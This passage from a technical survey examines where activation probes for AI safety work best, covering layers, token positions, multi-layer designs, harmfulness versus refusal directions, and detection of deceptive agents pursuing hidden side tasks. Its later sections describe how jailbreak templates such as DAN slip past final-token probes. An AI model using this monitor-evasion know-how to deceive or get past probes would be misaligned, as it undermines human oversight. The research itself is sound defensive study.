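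In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of reading a model's activations on the same multiple-choice questions. With the logit lens, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed roughly flat until 40–60% depth and then rose sharply. With a separate linear probe at each layer, accuracy peaked at 25–75% depth and then declined. Probes therefore became less accurate in the late layers even as those layers became more useful for the model's own answer.

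Evidence from image models suggests that the training objective affects which layers work best. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared five image models. The one trained to predict the next image patch was most accurate at intermediate layers, like a language model. The other four had different objectives, and their accuracy improved up to the final layer.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that intermediate layers could beat the last one in image models that weren't trained to predict the next patch, especially when the test images were unlike the training images. When they fine-tuned a model on the task being probed, the mid-layer peak disappeared and accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. So the last layers seem to specialise in whatever the model was trained to do,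 such as predicting the next token. This also fits Alain and Bengio's result for ResNet-50, where the probes tested the same image-classification task the network had learned.

If this account is right, the last layers should be worst for safety probes that detect properties of the existing text and better for probes that forecast the model's own output. Results from the *SafeSwitch* probes fit the prediction about forecasts, but those from Long and colleagues' probes fit it less well.

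### Middle layers compress the text

Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers work well because they keep the meaning of a text and discard irrelevant detail. They measure compression with matrix-based entropy. Put the vectors of a text's $N$ tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K = ZZ^\top$, which contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. The general formula is

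$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Four token vectors of equal length at right angles give $p_i = 1/4$ and an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0. A low value means a few directions account for most of the variation.

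"Layer by Layer" (Skean et al., 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard text-embedding benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average absolute gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. In Pythia, a family of next-token models, the entropy of the representations also dipped in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was larger in larger models.

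However, the same experiments show that middle layers can outperform the last layer without a large dip in entropy. They did so in BERT, which reads text in both directions and kept its entropy high throughout, and in Mamba, which uses a different architecture and had a fairly flat entropy curve. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in Llama3-8B's layers and performance on a broad knowledge test, so layers with lower entropy tended to do better. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but it scored only 26.8% on the test, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little performance to explain.

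There is also a simpler cause for most of the dip. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vector of the special token at the start of the text becomes enormous in the middle layers, often thousands of times longer than before. Let $M$ be that vector's squared length, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the other vectors align with it. They prove that the share of variation in the largest direction is at least

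$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

so the share approaches 1 as $M$ grows. In the example of four vectors at right angles, making one vector 100 times longer cuts the entropy from 1.39 to about 0.003, although the other three are exactly as distinct as before.

An experiment confirmed that the starting token's giant vector causes the dip in entropy. When researchers removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to that token in Llama-3-8B, the vector stayed at a normal length and entropy stayed around 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, the giant vector formed in several stages, and the researchers had to block all of them to remove the dip.

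Safety probes usually read tokens other than the starting one, so low entropy alone is weak evidence about the vectors they use. Entropy also measures how tokens differ within a single text, whereas a probe has to separate one text from another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps, because many attention heads in these layers attend mostly to the starting token and so add almost nothing, which limits further mixing between tokens. They also note that probe accuracy peaks while entropy is low. But they define the low-entropy phase as 20% to 85% of depth, so almost any peak away from the ends of the network would fall inside it.

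Middle layers do seem to make some irrelevant details less prominent, although entropy is a poor way to measure this. Probes for surface detail provide better evidence. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that a token's identity is hardest to read around the middle of the network and becomes somewhat easier to read in later layers.

### Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle

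In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that representations expand in the middle layers. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways nearby activations differ. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when crumpled into a ball.

Cheng and colleagues estimate dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going $2^{1/d}$ times as far. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in twenty. They measured these distance ratios for the last tokens of 20-token passages, using 50,000 passages from each of three text collections and five models with 32 layers each.

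The activations had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, this dimension peaked between about layers 7 and 20. The peak shrank sharply when the researchers shuffled the words and was absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect language processing that the models learned.

The peak also coincided with a change in what probes could detect. Around its start, probes became less accurate at recovering sentence length. Within the peak, they were at or near their most accurate at detecting swapped words or an out-of-place word. The accuracy of linear probes for toxic comments and film review sentiment also levelled off there. In the fifth model, OPT, the dimension peaked later, between layers 17 and 23, and probe accuracy on the language tasks levelled off later too. This is good evidence that the peak and probe accuracy are connected, although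 it comes from a single model. Cheng and colleagues say that establishing a causal link would need further experiments, such as removing layers or constraining their dimension.

Intrinsic dimension doesn't explain the decline, however, because the toxicity and sentiment probes stayed accurate after the dimension fell. The peak in dimension may mark the point where the model has finished a first full analysis of the text, which would be another sign that early layers have not yet combined the context.

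The expansion is compatible with the drop in entropy because the two measures describe different things. Skean and colleagues compared all the tokens of one text, where a single very large vector can dominate, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts, which is closer to a probe's task. The toxicity probe from Cheng and colleagues is also one of the few direct links between these general studies and safety, and its curve plateaus with no clear peak in the middle.

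### Vector size, penalties and the choice of layer

Part of the pattern may come from how researchers train and compare probes. Suppose the average activations of two classes are a distance $\delta$ apart. A probe that reads along the line between them needs a weight vector of length $g/\delta$ to separate their average scores by $g$. The usual penalty on large weights is then

$$\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = \lambda\,\frac{g^2}{\delta^2}$$

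If activations at one layer are ten times larger than at another, a probe can achieve the same separation with weights a tenth as large, which reduces a penalty on squared weights to a hundredth. A penalty of fixed strength therefore restrains probes most at layers with small activations. Lad and colleagues found that the outputs of the feed-forward networks grow with depth and peak in the final layers, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow at around 40–60% depth. The penalty alone would therefore tend to favour late layers, so it could exaggerate the rise in probe performance towards the middle layers but not cause the fall after them.

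Late layers can also be harder to probe because a signal written by a middle layer becomes a small part of the activation vector if later layers add much larger outputs. This especially affects difference-of-means probes, which don't adjust their direction to cancel unrelated variation. Bajwa and Poesio rescale each entry of the activation before fitting logistic regression, which corrects for differences in the size of the entries. But rescaling entries one by one may not bring out a signal that is spread over many of them in a direction with little variation.

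*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) contains an extreme example. Probes on the full activations identified which of ten languages a word came from with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. The researchers then split the activations into the main directions, which cover 98% of the variance, and the rest. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and several others, probes on the main directions fell to about 9% accuracy, no better than guessing, while probes on the remaining directions reached at least 99%. This never happened in the OPT and XGLM families. Anyone who keeps only the main directions to save memory could therefore conclude that a layer lacks information it has.

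Odonnat and colleagues' study gives the best measure of how much the choice of activation within a layer matters. They trained over 54,000 linear probes on nine language models, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The probes read the residual stream and the intermediate results inside each layer. They usually worked best on the normalised activation just before the feed-forward network. The model produces this activation by taking the residual stream after the attention block, dividing each token's vector by a measure of its overall size, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant.

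The table shows a probe's average accuracy on the last layer's residual stream, and how many percentage points that accuracy changes when the probe reads at 60% depth instead.

| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
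| Llama3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Moving the probe to 60% depth gained about 0.5 points on average with the ordinary residual stream, but 2.44 points with the normalised activation, so most of the gain came from changing which activation the probe read at that depth. One likely reason is that Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the text's tokens before training the probe. Without normalisation, tokens with long vectors count for more in that average. The normalised activation also differs in its learned constants and leaves out the layer's feed-forward output, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

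Vector size can't be the whole explanation, because probes on the normalised activations were also most accurate at intermediate layers, at about 70% depth in Qwen3 and about 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3. Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth because it was the average of the best depths on these same tasks, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new tasks.

The bias from picking the best-scoring layer also affects these general studies. Skean and colleagues' earlier paper reports that Pythia-410M's best layer was not its last on 96.6% of tasks, but chance alone could produce nearly the same figure. The model has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good and the differences were pure noise, the best layer would not be the last on 23 out of 24 tasks, or 96%. The average gain of 3.5 points, from 49.8% to 53.3%, is more informative, though the same bias makes it somewhat too high. The smooth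 hump in Skean and colleagues' later curves is stronger evidence, since each point averages 32 tasks and noise would be unlikely to produce that shape.

The early layers lack context and the last layers are specialised, which together explain the basic shape of the curve. Vector size and selection affect the peak's apparent height and exact position. The case that compression itself helps a probe is weaker.

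### Readable information and used information

A peak in probe accuracy shows where information is easy to read. The model may use that information at other layers, or use different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, using the setting from Long and colleagues in which the model is instructed to answer deceptively.

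They read layer 20, next to the layer where Long and colleagues' probes peaked, and split its activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set, here 16,384. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, so a probe with weights $w$ has the approximate score

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

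plus a constant. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely the feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had little in common. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared in both, although about 2.4 would be expected by chance.

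The researchers then removed features from the activation and let the model finish its answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements when 16 features were removed and 27% when 54 were. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features that only the probe relied on had a much larger effect on the probe's score. When the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

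Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the features affected which word the model chose regardless of whether the statement was true. The experiment tested one probe at one layer, and the autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly. The experiment still shows that a probe can be accurate while giving much of its weight to features that hardly affect the answer.

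That may be acceptable for a monitor, which only has to detect deception, not control it. But features with little effect on behaviour could change, for example after further training, and the probe would then stop working without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

Bajwa and Poesio chose the best layer for detecting each behaviour and, separately, the best layers for steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations to change what the model does. To find the steering layers, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a transcript without the behaviour, such as an honest reply, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They then added the difference-of-means direction to the activations at the transcript's tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "no" towards "yes". For each behaviour, they chose the five consecutive layers with the largest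 total effect.

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |

For sycophancy and high stakes, the best steering layers end nine or ten layers before the best detection layer. Part of this gap probably comes from the steering test. Bajwa and Poesio steered only at the transcript's tokens, but the model produces its answer at a later token, so the change can reach the answer only through attention. If attention has already copied the relevant information by layer 15, steering the transcript at layer 19 is too late to affect the answer, even if the behaviour is easy to detect there.

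The test also measures how the model judges a transcript rather than how it behaves. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model while it wrote replies to new kinds of deception and high-stakes prompts, another language model's ratings of the behaviour barely changed. The direction therefore affects the model's answer to a question at the steering layers, but the behaviour may originate elsewhere.

Steering and detection sometimes work best at the same layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a study of a 28-layer model in which linear probes and steering both worked best at layer 15, just past the middle. The study covered properties including hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

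## Reading several layers at once

The best layer depends on the property being detected, the model and sometimes the test data, so a developer who reads only one layer may choose a poor one. Reading several layers makes this choice matter less. It can also give the probe information that is hard to extract from any single layer, such as how an activation changed between two layers. However, the probe then has more weights, so it needs more storage during training and can more easily overfit, learning accidental patterns in the training texts.

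### Joining layers into one vector

The simplest method is to lay a token's activations end to end and train one linear probe on the result. For $k$ chosen layers, the joined vector and its score are

$$\psi = [h^{(\ell_1)};\dots;h^{(\ell_k)}], \qquad \text{score} = w\cdot\psi + b = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\cdot h^{(\ell_j)} + b$$

where $w_j$ is the part of $w$ that applies to layer $\ell_j$. The score is a sum of one linear score per layer, but training fits all the weights together.

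Fitting one probe to the joined activations of several layers matters because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The difference $h^{(20)} - h^{(10)}$ is what layers 11 to 20 added, and a joined probe can compute it by giving the two layers opposite weights. Suppose one entry of the activation at layer 10 is a number $n$ that varies widely between texts and is unrelated to deception. At layer 20 the same entry is $n + s$, where $s$ is +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. A probe on that entry at layer 10 has an AUROC of 0.5, and one at layer 20 does little better if $n$ varies enough. A joined probe with weights of −1 on layer 10 and +1 on layer 20 recovers $s$ and classifies every text correctly.

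A joined linear probe still can't multiply one layer's entries by another's, so it would fail on the earlier example of agreement and truth even if the two entries came from different layers.

### Averaging one probe per layer

A developer can instead train a separate probe on each layer and average their outputs:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma\left(w_j\cdot h^{(\ell_j)} + b_j\right)$$

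where $\sigma$ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability.

Each probe learns from one layer only, so the average can't exploit the difference between layers in the example above. Its main benefit is to reduce noise. If each layer's score has an error with variance $v$, and the errors at any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

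$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging probe scores from six layers would cut the standard deviation of the error by 59% if the layers' errors were independent, but by only 9% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. High correlations are likely because nearby layers share most of the residual stream.

A layer with no useful signal can also make the average less accurate. To avoid this, *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, drops any layer whose probe has a training loss above 0.6. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the paper's balanced data, so the rule drops only layers whose probes have barely learned anything. It removed no layers from the paper's final probes.

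### Attention across layers

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, let a small network decide how much to use each layer. They wanted to detect wrong answers to factual and reasoning questions. Their probe takes the activations at the token that ends the response and shrinks each layer's vector to 128 numbers with a learned matrix $P$. It treats the results as a sequence with one item per layer and runs one or two rounds of attention over them. A linear classifier then reads a summary vector. Leaving out some details of the network, the summary is

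$$z = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,VPh^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{q\cdot KPh^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot KPh^{(m)}}}$$

where $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $q$ is a learned vector. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ depend on the activations, so the probe can rely on different layers for different texts. A joined linear probe applies the same weights to every text.

On five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the attention probe's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. This comparison favors the attention probe because the last layer is often not the best one. A harder test trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using twenty pairs of datasets. The attention probe's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher on four models, and 1.6% lower on the fifth, than that of a probe on the single layer that did best on validation data.

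Most of this gain may come from using all the layers, and little from attention. Suresh and colleagues also tried shrinking each layer's activation, joining the results and applying a linear classifier. The shrinking is also linear as they describe it, so the whole method is a linear probe on the joined layers. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.826 to 0.831 on one set of trivia questions and 0.869 to 0.871 on a second. The attention probe scored 0.820 on the first set and 0.866 on the second.

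The attention probe did better when the researchers trained on those questions and tested on facts about cities, but it beat a joined probe of similar size by only 0.006 in one case and 0.014 in the other. Those leads are smaller than the variation in its own scores between training runs (0.010 and 0.026), and no probe scored above 0.58.

The axial probe in *Telling FIBS* applies attention to tokens as well as layers. It shrinks each cell of the grid to 256 numbers and passes the grid through four blocks. In each block, attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones within a layer, and then between layers at the same token. This takes less computation than attention between all cells. With $T$ tokens and $k$ layers, a block makes about $kT^2 + Tk^2$ comparisons instead of $(kT)^2$. For 500 tokens and six layers, that is about 1.5 million instead of 9 million.

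### Covariance over tokens

Another way to combine features is to measure how often they occur together. In Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, Dooms, Wang and Pearce (2026) propose this for models of DNA. They start from the matrix $X$, whose rows are the activations of a sequence's $T$ tokens, and compute

$$M = \frac{1}{T}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that shrink each activation. Each entry of $M$ is the average, over tokens, of the product of two learned features.

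These products preserve information that averaging the activations loses. For example, suppose two texts have two tokens each, and two features are either 0 or 1 at each token. In the first text, both features are 1 at the first token and 0 at the second. In the second text, each feature is 1 at a different token. Both texts have the same average activation, (0.5, 0.5), but the average product is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

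Goodfire's method combines activations across tokens, and its published tests did not cover safety or combining layers. In experiments on a DNA model that the researchers describe as small-scale, it raised AUROC for predicting gene function by 8.4% over averaging.

FAR.AI adapted a related, unpublished Goodfire design to read several layers. Its probe rescales each token's activations at six layers to a standard size, joins them into a vector $f_t$ and projects that vector to 64 numbers, $g_t = W^\top f_t$. Over the $n$ tokens it reads, it then computes the covariance

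$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_t$. Because the layers are already joined, the products in $C$ can combine a feature from one layer with a feature from another, which a linear probe can't do. The probe takes a matrix square root of a slightly adjusted $C$, extracts 256 learned features from it, and adds 64 averages from a separate projection. A linear classifier turns these 320 numbers into a score. The order of the tokens makes no difference to the result, except through what the language model itself has written into the activations.

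### All the layers of Claude Sonnet 4

The most direct evidence that extra layers help comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The researchers trained linear probes on activations joined across layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people looking for weaknesses had tried to obtain such content. The training data included no exchanges from these people. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use.

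The probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently let through more. The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

This test varies the number of layers while keeping the probe linear, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of layers than most comparisons do. Each extra layer also adds weights, which a joined linear probe needs to use that layer. Overfitting was probably not a serious problem, because the researchers used only about a quarter of their training data and found that more didn't help. The result covers one model and one kind of harm, and the size of the effect may depend on the strict threshold and the training method, which included smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens.

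Reading every layer costs very little once the probe is trained. A linear probe on $L$ layers of width $d$ needs $Ld$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for which they use 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

These dimensions are wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the model's architecture, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The correct figure is

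$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 = 666{,}624$$

The correction increases the probe's computation by 77%, but the probe still needs very little. A language model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations per token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the language part of Gemma 3 4B, so using that model as a separate monitor would take about 7.8 billion operations per token, over 11,000 times as many as the probe. The 27-billion-parameter model itself uses about 81,000 times as many operations as the probe.

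A joined linear probe doesn't need to keep the activations in memory either. Its score is a sum over layers, so the system can add each layer's contribution as the model computes that layer.

### Four probe designs on the same six layers

*Telling FIBS* compares four ways of combining layers on much larger models than Suresh and colleagues used. Its probes detect statements that the model believes to be false. They are trained on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. Half of the transcripts contain such a statement. About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question about the conversation and an honest or false answer. Another 18% come from models playing deception games, under pressure to lie, or continuing a disreputable character's part. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting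 what a software tool returned.

The researchers balanced the data for label, length and number of messages, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the transcripts came from models other than the ones they probed, and only 5.5% include reasoning.

All four probes read the residual stream at depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, and in half of the runs they are also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The probes read the agent's answer to an added question and had to distinguish steps at or after the start of the side task from all other steps. The table gives the results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

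| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it combines layers | Trained parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | Last token | Averages six outputs | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Averaged small networks | Last token | Averages six outputs | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Last user and assistant turns | Joins layers, then projects | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | Last user and assistant turns | Attention across layers | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

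On the other large models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider in BashArena, a second set of agent tasks. There the covariance and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the added question, while the other two scored 0.73 to 0.85.

These results don't show that reading six layers is better than reading one, because every probe read the same six. The two best probes also read many more tokens and can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The number of parameters can't fully explain their higher scores, since the averaged networks had the most parameters and still scored lower. But either the extra tokens or the joint use of layers could have caused the gap.

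Training may also explain part of it. The researchers tuned each design on a Qwen model and used the same settings everywhere. On Kimi K3, different settings would have raised the small networks' mean AUROC on validation data from 0.917 to 0.946. Both last-token designs also did best at the highest learning rate tried, and their losses were still falling there, so a wider search could probably have improved them.

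The ranking of the probes also depends on the measure. At a 1% false-positive rate, the averaged linear probes caught more side-task steps than any other probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. A cleaner test of layers would use linear probes on only the last token, and compare the best single layer, the average of six probes, and one probe on the concatenated activations of all six layers.

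### When one layer is enough

One well-chosen layer is often enough when labelled texts are scarce or when the aim is a good overall ranking. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared linear probes on all layers with those on a single layer, fixed in advance at a depth of 0.8. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm, the single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.965 and the all-layer probe had 0.961. On ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, the all-layer probe scored slightly higher than the single-layer probe, at 0.892.

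This is consistent with Anthropic's result because Anthropic counted missed attacks at a strict threshold, which AUROC predicts poorly. A developer with a strict limit on false alarms and plenty of training data has more reason to read many layers.

Other studies report larger gains from reading several layers, but they also changed other things. On Llama-3.1-8B, *ForeSight* reached a mean F1 of 73.13 by combining layers, at least 12 points more than its single-layer probes. It also selects a small set of entries from the activations, which on another model raised F1 from 80.00 with the full activations to 86.68. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), probes that learned how to weight tokens and layers detected toxic messages better than probes with fixed reading locations, but the gain could have come from weighting the tokens.

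The risk of overfitting grows with the number of layers. Reading all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B instead of one raises the number of weights in a linear probe from 8,192 to 655,360. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data had about 490 training texts. With so many more weights than texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, unless a regularization penalty prevents it. Small neural networks have even more weights. When *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaced its linear probes with small networks, reading the single layer worked better than reading all layers together on both datasets, and overfitting is a likely reason.

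More complex probes also take more work to train. FAR.AI tried 16 combinations of training settings for the linear probe and 32 for each of the other designs.

Storage is often the largest practical cost, because researchers usually save activations so that they can train many probes without running the language model again. For 100,000 texts of 500 tokens each, with two bytes per number, the activations of Llama 3 70B would take up:

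| Layers saved | Last token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 GB | 0.8 TB |
| Six | 10 GB | 4.9 TB |
| All 80 | 131 GB | 66 TB |

Saving every layer is therefore manageable for a last-token probe but takes a lot of storage for one that learns from every token. Saving six evenly spaced layers cuts storage by a factor of 13 and still covers most of the network, although Anthropic's result suggests the probe may lose some accuracy without the other layers.

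## Which tokens carry the signal

A probe reads activations at chosen layers and token positions. Because attention is causal, the activations at each position can depend only on the text up to that point, so different positions suit probes that detect different things.

| Position | Text the activation can draw on | What probes look for there |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the request | Part of the request | Harmful content so far |
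| Last token of the request | The whole request | Whether the request is harmful |
| Template tokens before the reply | The whole request, plus a signal that the reply comes next | Whether the model will refuse |
| Reasoning | The request and the reasoning so far | Whether the reply will be unsafe |
| Answer words | Everything up to the claim itself | Whether the claim is true |
| Final token of the reply | The whole exchange | Whether the reply is true, deceptive or harmful |

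Template tokens are special tokens that chat software puts around each message to mark where a turn begins and ends. The model processes a few of them after the last word of a request and before it starts its reply.

### The end of the request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, where the template ends. They found a clear difference, even though the template tokens are the same for every request. They made the comparison because they had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

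Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether a probe has learned harmfulness or refusal. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused.

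At the request's last token, activations for harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and those for harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the template, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues write that they also checked adjacent positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the request's last token.

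The difference between the cluster averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues report in their conference slides that the cosine similarity of the two directions in Llama 2 is about 0.1, which means they are nearly at right angles.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the two directions apart. They told the model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues accept that the refusal direction may simply make words such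 as "No" and "Sorry" more likely, and describe its effect as shallow.

Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a probe for harmfulness can still catch them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the request's last token. On a Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Persuasion was one of the detector's best cases, but they describe its performance across all the jailbreak methods as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's.

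The layer also affects how much the choice between the two positions matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so only the token position differed. The directions were most alike at around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. A probe in the middle layers may therefore pick up a mixture of harmfulness and refusal at either token.

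Harmfulness also remains readable at the end of the prompt, even if the activations there separate mainly by refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a linear probe for harmful intent at the final input token reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Changing how the model ran a single layer turned refusals into harmful answers in six combinations of prompt and layer. In the examples the paper describes in detail, the layer-16 probe had clearly identified the request as harmful, so a correct reading there doesn't guarantee a refusal.

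### Harmful requests inside longer prompts

A jailbreak often surrounds the harmful request with other text, such as a role-play scenario, so the last token of the prompt may come long after the harmful words. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how this affects probes that read only the final prompt token. The probes followed the *SafeSwitch* design, and their training data contained plain harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks. Doda tested them on held-out harmful requests, both alone and inside jailbreak templates.

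| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts that sound unsafe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes already raised many false alarms on the harmless prompts, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have caused even more. Making the probe larger didn't reliably help either. On OLMo3, widening the probe's first layer from 64 to 1,024 reduced detection of jailbreaks from 63.6% to 55.7%.

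Doda then ran the same probes over every token of the prompt and could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the jailbreaks that the probes had missed. In all 279, the probe flagged the request's tokens but missed the prompt at the final token.

A high score somewhere in the request is weak evidence by itself, because the same probes also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless test prompt. Doda has better evidence from a statistical model, fitted to the same plain prompts, of how the activations change from one token of the user's message to the next. This model caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. The user's tokens therefore seem to contain information that the final-token probes miss. However, Doda has not yet run tests that control for the length of the jailbreak,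 so length could explain part of the gain.

Doda's explanation is that the surrounding text shifts the final token's vector away from the direction the probe learned. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest another contributing cause. A probe at the end of the template may rely partly on refusal, which a successful jailbreak suppresses.

Moving the probe back to the request's last token would solve only some of these cases. Chua and colleagues measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

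- DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact.
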